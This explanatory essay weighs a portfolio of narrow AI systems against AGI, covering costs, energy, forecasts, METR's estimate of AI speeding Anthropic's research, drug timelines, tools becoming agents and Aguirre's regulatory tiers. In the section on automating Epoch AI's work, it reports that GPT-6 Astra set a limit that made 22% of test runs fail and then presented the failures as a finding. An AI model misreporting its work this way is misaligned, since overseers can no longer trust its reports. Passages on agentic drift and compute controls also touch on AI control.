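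The last row of the table matters most to anyone paying for work. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and reasoning models write so many more tokens per task that the increase has cancelled out the fall in price per token. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that businesses using AI also pay for retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and that these costs fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score.

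Investors may be subsidising the low prices, as another reader suspected, but a constant subsidy would not make prices keep falling. To explain a 13-fold drop every year, the subsidy would have to keep growing enormously, but Anthropic's operating costs are now only slightly above its revenue.

Narrow systems benefit unevenly from the falling price of AI. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing power. This implies that hardware gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year, since six such falls in a row multiply to roughly 13, the yearly fall for AI. Narrow systems benefit fully from cheaper hardware. The rest of the fall in AI's price comes from better models and training methods, and from competition between sellers. A specialist built on a small language model can benefit from many of those gains, as Nvidia's programming model did when it learned from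 a larger general one. A weather or protein model can benefit from fewer, and it may have only one or two competitors.

Cheaper computing also saves little where most of the money goes to other things. By the earlier estimates, computing was about 0.3% of the cost of AlphaFold, so free computing would hardly have changed the total. Waymo would still need cars, maps and staff to help the cars when they stop. Falling prices therefore make general models more competitive in office work and programming, but do much less to reduce costs in the domains that take up most of the portfolio's budget.

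### Whether small specialists would save energy

Belova and colleagues, the Princeton group that proposed societies of small models, argue that this way of counting costs leaves out energy. They say training once used the most power, but serving now uses more because people use the models constantly and reasoning models need far more computation per question. A society would activate only the specialists each question needs. They expect its energy use to be "orders of magnitude smaller", small enough for phones.

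The premise that serving models costs more than training them is probably right for the industry as a whole, or soon will be, although leaked figures suggest that Anthropic still spent slightly more on training in 2025.

The size of the saving depends on assumptions about which models answer a question and how much each writes. The computation to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses at a time. Nvidia's large general model uses 55 billion, and Belova and colleagues' specialists would have between 3 and 32 billion. In the table below, a society answers a question with a coordinator and two specialists, and each of the three writes as much as the large model would alone.

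| Size of each small model | One specialist alone | Coordinator and two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 18 times less computation | 6 times less |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.7 times less | 1.7 times more |

So a society of the larger specialists would use more computation than the model it replaced. Repeated attempts can also cancel the saving, because a model with an eighteenth of the parameters uses just as much computation if it needs eighteen tries. But the biggest commercial models may be far larger than Nvidia's. The three smallest models would need about 60 times less computation than one that used 550 billion parameters at a time.

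Energy use depends on more than the amount of computation. A specialist on a phone could use more energy per token than the same specialist in a data centre, because a data centre can process many people's requests together and load the model's parameters from memory once for all of them, while a phone has to load them for one person.

The saving also comes from the model's small size, and a general model can be small too. Specialised training improves quality at a given size. The programming contests support Belova and colleagues here, because Nvidia's small specialist roughly matched a general model that used 18 times as many parameters. But if general models kept getting cheaper 13-fold a year, they would close an 18-fold gap in about fourteen months unless the specialists improved as well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly argues that the burden of serving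 costs in general may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling.

Electricity is a fairly small part of a data centre's cost. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, and all its running costs, including electricity, are $0.9 billion a year, or $4.5 billion over five years. Pollution and pressure on local power grids are stronger reasons to save energy, but cheaper models may not reduce either if people respond by using AI more.

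### What the spending has returned

Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how different it would be without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, building data centres had raised GDP, the value of everything the country produces, by about 0.3%. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%.

The effect is small because American companies buy most of the equipment abroad. The extra spending was worth 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which add to other countries' output. The extra demand also pushed up interest rates, which discouraged other building. A year earlier, Furman had calculated that without data centres and related technology, US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%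 in the first half*. But that calculation subtracted the spending without accounting for what would have replaced it or how much of it went abroad.

Epoch AI thinks the official statistics miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States by designing chips that are made overseas, and so understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. That would make the boom's contribution larger than in Furman's model, though still far smaller than the spending.

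Both figures measure spending on building AI. Spending the same money on empty warehouses would give the economy a similar boost during construction. Comparing the two paths requires counting what people produce with the models, which Furman leaves out. He sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects on national productivity so far, and think its recent improvement began before generative AI spread. Most firms in their data use AI lightly or not at all.

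Programming should show the effects earliest, because programmers took up AI quickly and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging, but developers whose managers count code changes have a reason to split their work into smaller ones.

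Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The weak-link model can reproduce the rises in coding and releases if the elasticity is 1/2 and coding makes up about 36% of the cost of producing a release. Unlimited free code would then raise releases by only 56%, because someone still has to decide what to build, then review and test it. Downloads may lag because people already have most of the software they want.

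Broad models haven't removed those other steps yet. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its index of capabilities.

National statistics will also miss some of what people gain, such as a patient's better understanding of a diagnosis from a free chatbot. Revenue gives a rough lower bound on the value to paying customers, who presumably expect the service to be worth at least its price. That value is already considerable, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. These services are only a few years old, and firms often take much longer than that to reorganise around a new technology.

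### The bill for an aligned superintelligence

The earlier estimate for a portfolio of 1,000 narrow AIs was $225 billion with sharing and $719 billion without. At $440 billion a year, the extra US spending on data centres would pass the lower figure in about six months and the higher one in about twenty. Comparing development costs alone is fairer, because the data centres also serve users and the portfolio estimate leaves out running costs. If five laboratories each spent $17 billion a year, half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025, on research and training, their combined spending would reach $225 billion in under three years and $719 billion in about eight and a half.

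On these very rough figures, the two approaches cost similar amounts to develop. Von Wendt concedes that the portfolio may cost more, but this is unproven for general-purpose models. The laboratories' spending has produced systems that help with a great deal of office work and programming, while the portfolio's money would go mainly on physical jobs and new data.

Neither sum includes an aligned superintelligence, because the spending so far hasn't produced one. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself. If that worked, later progress might need much less human labour, though perhaps not fewer chips. Mowshowitz also thinks the company's filing plays down both the danger and how much it would pay for safety, so investors can't use it to estimate the cost of alignment.

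Safety has already had some cost. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A developer in that position loses expected sales and may have to repeat part of the training. Failures in a more capable model might take longer to find and fix. If alignment requires an idea nobody has had yet, more spending may not produce it by a given date.

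The fall in prices doesn't help to estimate the remaining cost either, because the price of a given level of performance starts to fall only after a laboratory has paid to build a model that reaches it.

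## How soon each path would deliver

AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy in 2020, yet six years later US regulators have not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Years can pass before an AI makes a discovery, and more years before people benefit from it, so a forecast of when an AI will exist is weak evidence of when people will benefit.

The narrow systems in a portfolio would become available at different times. AlphaFold took about four years to develop, and Waymo took eleven to open its taxi service to the public. Both are already in use, but nobody has started building most of the thousand systems a large portfolio might need. AGI's capabilities would probably arrive over a much shorter period than a portfolio's, but forecasters disagree by decades about when.

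### Forecasts of AGI and superintelligence

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Some were asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines could do every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

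The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, builds forecasting models instead of running polls. One of its milestones is a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human research team. Another is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the first in 2027 and think the second could follow within months, if nobody deliberately slows development.

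| Who | Forecast event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |

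The group's forecasts change a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November change came mainly from a single report on Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

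Lifland and colleagues then projected the new trend in several ways and got dates for the AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's account of its own automation, or researchers' impressions of how much AI helps them, and an error in those figures would affect several of the results. The group also says it doesn't know why its earlier model was wrong.

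### How past forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Many came from LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events). Most of the panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and AI reached that level in April. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

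Researchers' forecasts were least accurate for mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

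Company leaders' forecasts came closest. Todd found that what they forecast for the next six months generally happened in six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, an especially fast scenario, was also only somewhat too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put real progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised that to about 75%.

This record is a good reason to distrust late dates such as 2047, but it covers only 18 months, and the misses had a common cause. Todd attributes many of his misses to uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. It did, so forecasts of test scores and task lengths were both too low, and if the trend broke, they could all be too high.

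Forecasters underestimated how fast the technology would improve, but their economic forecasts were much more accurate. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The shortest forecasts depend on self-improvement. There is no agreed figure for the share of AI research that AI now does, partly because there was no good list of the tasks involved. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run. It rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI gives no overall share. A count of automated tasks could mislead anyway, since one unautomated task can hold up the rest.

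In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR instead measured the speed of progress. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

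The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

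Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2", but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

A controlled trial would be better evidence, but AI has become so useful that trials are hard to run. METR (2026) found that developers who expected the most help from AI were avoiding a study that would have made them do some tasks without it. Participants also withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR concluded that it had probably underestimated the speed-up.

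### Whether experiments limit the speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. Suppose better methods used to supply 60% of progress and extra computing power the other 40%. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods must supply 160% of the old total for progress to double, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times.

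Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that

pace of new methods = √(researchers' output × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays on its old trend, making progress 2.7 times as fast requires about seven times the research output, since 2.7² is 7.3. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the requirement at around ten times. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. If the acceleration keeps reinforcing itself, Cotra's simplest projection gives superintelligence within a year.

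Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with much faster researchers has good reason to give them more computing power too. In his version of the formula, researchers' output has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. A 2.7-fold rise in both is then enough to explain the acceleration, without researchers becoming ten times as productive. He estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain its result, but this doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, because experiments are a separate use of computing power.

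The dispute over AI's share is partly about how to assign credit, because on Tadepalli's account AI makes the extra experiments worth paying for. The forecasts depend on whether progress can keep accelerating even if the supply of chips can't. Both formulas assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, so faster researchers could always make up for scarce computing power. With an elasticity of 1/2 and equal weights, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the pace of new methods while computing power stayed on its old trend, which is less than the 2.7-fold increase in the example. So if METR's estimate is right, either faster researchers can make up for limited experiments fairly well or Anthropic has been running many more experiments. Only the first explanation would support Cotra's projection if chips became scarce. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would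 stop further acceleration over the next year.

Faster AI research would help both paths, because developers of narrow AIs can use the same coding tools and training methods. It would help these developers less where missing data or slow testing of a physical machine holds them back.

### Whether AI can do whole jobs

To make researchers ten times as productive, AI would have to help with nearly all of their work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. If a tenth of the work still took as long as before, they could be at most ten times as productive, even if AI did the rest instantly.

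Epoch AI's tests suggest that publicly available models can't yet reliably do its staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks, such as planning a research project, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models averaged 65%, where 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the test runs could give no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

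In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Work that averages 82% could still save an employee a lot of time, but someone has to find and fix the faults. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

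AI also scores low on freelance work but is improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes a paid project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, to a standard the client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rise from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the rise may be due to better software around the models.

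These results don't refute Anthropic's claims, because its staff use unreleased models and do a lot of programming, which AI does well. But the results make 2027 look early for AI that beats experts at virtually everything, unless self-improvement soon fixes the weaknesses in judgement that Epoch AI found.

### The compressed century

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. By that he means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The prediction applies to the AGI path because he has in mind AI that does everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

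Amodei argues that a few discoveries, mostly of new tools and techniques, drive much of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could have made many of them sooner. Scientists knew about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone turned them into a gene-editing tool. This is a good argument for faster discovery. A very capable AI that had read all of biology might notice several such opportunities in its first month.

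Experiments would take longer. Cells need time to grow, and a study of ageing in mice can take two or three years because mice live that long. Amodei accepts that experiments have an unavoidable delay and that scientists must repeat them to learn what they can't deduce. He expects AI to compensate by running many at once. That works when the experiments are independent, but if each three-year study depends on the result of the last, only three can be done in ten years, however many laboratories there are.

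He also expects better drugs to need shorter trials, and there is sound mathematics behind this. A standard trial that compares a drug with a placebo needs roughly 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while one four times as effective needs only 25. But testing safety takes many patients even when a drug works very well. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, a trial has to give the drug to about 3,000 people. Some harms also take years to appear, however large the trial is.

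Amodei cites the Covid-19 vaccines to show how fast approval can be. Moderna had a design within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first authorisations came that December. Regulators moved quickly, companies overlapped their trial stages, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Even so, testing took far longer than design. The trials could also finish in months because infections were common and protection began within weeks, advantages that a trial of a drug to prevent dementia would not have.

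A tenfold increase in the number of new treatments is more plausible than a tenfold cut in the time each one takes to reach patients. If AI produced ten times as many good drug candidates from 2030 and each took eight years to test, patients would see little difference until 2038 and a very large one afterwards. Hospitals would also have to find ten times as many trial patients, and manufacturers would need new factories, which take years to build and certify. So a century's worth of basic biology seems possible in the ten years after a superintelligence arrives, but a century's worth of treatments in ordinary use probably isn't.

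### Adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and institutions to take longer still. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't speed up the other two by the same amount. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades, as with electricity.

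The evidence from 2026 supports part of this. Todd found that revenue from AI had grown faster than superforecasters expected, and that workers were using AI for 5.7% of their tasks by the end of 2025, compared with the 4% that most forecasters predicted. Adoption of software has therefore been fairly quick, but there has been no large effect on GDP or employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

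Their argument is weaker when applied to a real superintelligence, an idea they reject as incoherent in its usual form. With electricity, human managers slowly worked out how to rearrange their factories. A superintelligence could do much of that planning itself and design products that required less rearrangement. To remain aligned, it would still need the consent of owners, regulators and voters.

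Neither path is clearly faster to adopt. A hospital that already uses a general model for letters can try it on discharge summaries the same afternoon, while one that relies on narrow systems has to buy and install another and train staff to use it. In regulated work, a narrow system has an advantage because examiners know what it is supposed to do and can test that one thing.

### One drug on both paths

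The table shows how long a new drug would take to get from the search for a target protein to most of the patients who need it. The durations are invented, but the first column resembles an ordinary drug programme. The narrow systems' 18 months for design is about what Insilico reported for its lung drug. The AGI durations assume that the system is aligned and far better than human experts, and that regulators trust its work enough to move faster.

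| Stage | Years today | With narrow AI | With AGI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a protein and designing a molecule | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Making and testing samples |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 | 1 | 1 | Months of doses |
| Phase 1 trial | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Watching for side effects |
| Phase 2 trial | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Waiting for the disease to respond |
| Phase 3 trial | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Finding and following many patients |
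| Regulator's review | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | A decision that officials must answer for |
| Reaching most patients | 3 | 3 | 2 | Factories, payment and training |
| Total | 16.5 | 13 | 8 | |

Narrow AI saves 3.5 years, all in design. In practice, it might also save some months in the trials by helping doctors find suitable patients. The AGI saves 8.5 years, which halves the total but is far less than a tenfold improvement.

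The AGI could save much more time by avoiding failures. Suppose the first two drugs for a disease fail in Phase 2 because they target the wrong protein, and each new attempt starts only after the last one fails. A working drug would take 36.5 years to reach patients today and 26 with narrow AI. An AGI would still need only eight years if it chose the right protein first, or 16 if it made the same two mistakes. It could choose better by, for example, studying people born with unusual versions of a protein, but some facts about the human body may be impossible to learn without giving people the drug. Companies can also try several proteins at once, which would shorten the wait on every path.

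The comparison depends on when the AGI arrives. A narrow project that starts in January 2027 and has no failures would get its drug to most patients in 2040. An AGI would have to arrive before 2032 to beat it. If AGI came in 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks quite possible, its drug would reach most patients in 2036. If it came in 2047, the date from the 2023 survey, they would wait until 2055. If the narrow project failed twice, its drug would arrive in 2053, and an AGI that avoided those failures would be quicker if it came before 2045.

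Time spent on alignment delays the AGI path. If AGI became possible in 2028 but developers spent five years making it safe, its drug would arrive in 2041, a year after the narrow project's. Waiting for AGI before starting would also delay the drug. If the narrow project began in 2027 and an aligned AGI took it over in January 2031, just before Phase 2, the drug would reach most patients by mid-2036. That is more than three years sooner than with narrow AI alone, and two and a half years sooner than if the AGI had to start from nothing.

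## Whether a restriction to narrow AI would last, and what it would cost

A narrow AI project that would deliver a drug in 2040 helps nobody if someone builds a misaligned AGI in 2035. The narrow approach therefore needs a restriction on general AI that lasts for decades, and the chance that the restriction fails is a disadvantage of the approach.

In an earlier example, permanent reliance on narrow AI was worth 40, an aligned AGI 100 and a misaligned one −100, which put the break-even probability of alignment at 70%. Suppose the restriction has an even chance of failing, and whoever breaks it builds AGI so hastily that it has only a 20% chance of being aligned. A failure is then worth −60, the narrow path as a whole is worth −10, and the break-even probability falls to 45%. If people instead use the time before a failure to study alignment, and this raises the later AGI's chance of being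 aligned to 60%, the break-even probability is 65%. A restriction that eventually fails can therefore still be worth having, depending on what people do before it fails.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, calls reliance on passive AI a "highly unstable equilibrium". A tool AI answers questions and leaves people to act, as Google Maps does, while an agent AI acts by itself, like a driverless car. Gwern expects users to keep moving from tools to agents for two reasons.

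Requiring human approval limits how fast a system can act. If a person accounts for half the time a trading firm takes over each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed, and a competitor that removes the person gets ahead. Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In chess tournaments where humans played with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

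The other reason is that agents can learn better, because they choose their own data. Suppose a program has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it can choose each dose to test, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten tests, whereas it would need roughly a thousand if the doses were picked at random. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

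*Tools want to become agents* describes another route. Someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the available resources. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

These arguments are about autonomy, which is separate from generality. AlphaGo and driverless cars choose their own actions but are still narrow, so a restriction on general AI could last even if all AI systems became agents, as long as each one kept to its own domain. But Gwern also expects the best agents to use search engines, databases and other software, and to design new networks. Each of these abilities makes an agent less narrow.

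Language models learned most of what they know passively, from fixed collections of text, so agency was less necessary for learning than Gwern's argument suggests. But Gwern noticed that GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents well. If a passive general model is that easy to turn into an agent, a rule that allows only passive ones will be hard to enforce.

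### What companies have built and bought

By 2026 companies were selling general-purpose agents to the public. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a customer's accounts. In December the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online companion to a book on AI risk, says that users want agents and laboratories make money by selling them.

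Businesses have also been buying general models they can adapt. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models with downloadable weights, the files of parameters needed to run a model. The chairs warned that removing these models later would take years, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). Even if a government stops a company from releasing its next model, it can't recall files that thousands of people have already copied.

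So far the market has developed as Gwern predicted. But customers made these choices when general models were legal, cheap and heavily promoted, so their behaviour shows how much pressure a restriction would face but doesn't prove that a law would fail. Waymo's growth over the same period shows that people will also pay for an agent that does one job.

### Narrow systems that combine or speed up AGI

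Von Wendt thinks AlphaFold is safe partly because it doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it has no reason to seek power or protect itself. But he worries in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* that a group of linked systems could develop goals of its own and start to improve itself. He proposes ensuring that no system "or set of systems" ever combines strategic self-awareness with the ability to plan and act.

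An inspector who examined systems one at a time could easily miss this. A company might own a planning system, a programming system and a purchasing system, none of them general. If it lets the planner order new software and pay for the computers to run it, the combination is much closer to an AGI than any of its parts. Von Wendt also mentions a slower failure described by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which systems that each pursue some local measure of success gradually create a world that nobody understands and that eventually breaks down.

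Narrow AI can also directly help someone build AGI. A program that writes code or designs chips is as useful to an AGI project as to a hospital. *LLMs as a planning overhang* calls language models that only make plans an "accelerant" for agents, because the first capable agents will be able to use excellent planning tools that already exist. The post predicts that researchers will build agents whatever anyone advises, so it suggests speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools. That advice makes sense only if nobody can stop agents from being built. If a restriction could work, the same reasoning suggests putting the closest watch on tools that do AI research and leaving protein predictors and weather models alone.

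### Aguirre's proposal

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes regulating systems by how many of his three properties they have, with limits on computing power as a backstop. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

| Tier | Systems covered | Examples | To train one | To release one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Basic spam filter | No requirement | No requirement |
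| 1 | Strong in one | AlphaFold, GPT-4 | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | o3 | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | GPT-6 Astra, on a strict reading | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on risk, alignment with human values and a permanent off-switch |
| 4 | Above either computing limit | Probably the newest frontier models | Prohibited | Prohibited |

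Aguirre himself rates AlphaFold, GPT-4 and o3 on some of the properties. If o3's autonomy is weak, it belongs in tier 2. The other examples come from applying his definitions.

The limits are 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. Only an international agreement could lift them. Developers would have to report any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A model's total includes the computation used to create any larger model that taught it, and an answer's total includes the computation of every network that contributed to it. The total for Nvidia's small programming model would therefore include the computation used to create the general model whose worked answers it learned from. These rules make it hard to get around the limits by linking many small systems, although a group of systems that stayed below the limits could still behave like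 an AGI.

Anyone who built a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm it did even if nobody had been careless. Every company involved would share that liability, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Developers would face only ordinary liability if they showed that a system was weak, narrow, passive, provably safe or used at most a tenth of the computing limits.

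Aguirre's plan for oversight relies on the chips. Manufacturers would add features for checking where a chip is, which other chips it may connect to and how much computation it has done. Large clusters would need regularly renewed permission to keep running. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would collect reports from each country. He thinks this is practical because one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips.

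Aguirre would still allow a great deal, including superhuman narrow systems, general systems at about human level, passive systems that only answer questions, and combinations whose workings people can follow. The essay *Keep the Future Human* argues in its chapter *Engineering the future* that people "may lose surprisingly little". Not all narrow systems would be treated lightly, since Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it were passive.

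The plan is therefore looser than von Wendt's. It would permit GPT-4, and also o3 after registration and audits. When Aguirre published it in March 2025, no existing model had used enough computing to reach its training limit. By his figures, about $500 million of Nvidia's B200 chips running at full speed would reach that limit in four months. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the newest frontier models have probably passed it. Any that haven't would need the guarantee in tier 3, which nobody yet knows how to give for a large neural network. The plan would now probably force companies to withdraw products that millions of people use, and they would have to withdraw more the longer governments wait.

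Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy addresses Gwern's point because it covers a passive model that any customer can turn into an agent. But it also puts nearly every expert-level general model in tier 3. Aguirre admits that raising one of the three properties tends to raise the others.

The limits would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If that held for general models, within five years a developer could use a hundredth of the computation, the level at which reporting begins, to build a model as capable as the original limit allowed. Regulators would have to cut the limit by 60% every year to hold ability constant. The same study found that hardware costs fell by about 30% a year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a forbidden model from $1 billion to about $1.7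 million in five years. Aguirre accepts that rules based on what models can do might eventually have to replace the limits, and presents the limits mainly as a way to gain time.

### Public and political support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with which Aguirre is affiliated, organised a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and politicians from both left and right, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement doesn't mention AGI, so someone could sign it and still want a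 human-level system.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults, published at the same time, in which 64% wanted no superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who said never and 34% who would accept it once it was safe. For expert-level AI, which is closer to AGI, 17% said never and 40% wanted to wait. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible.

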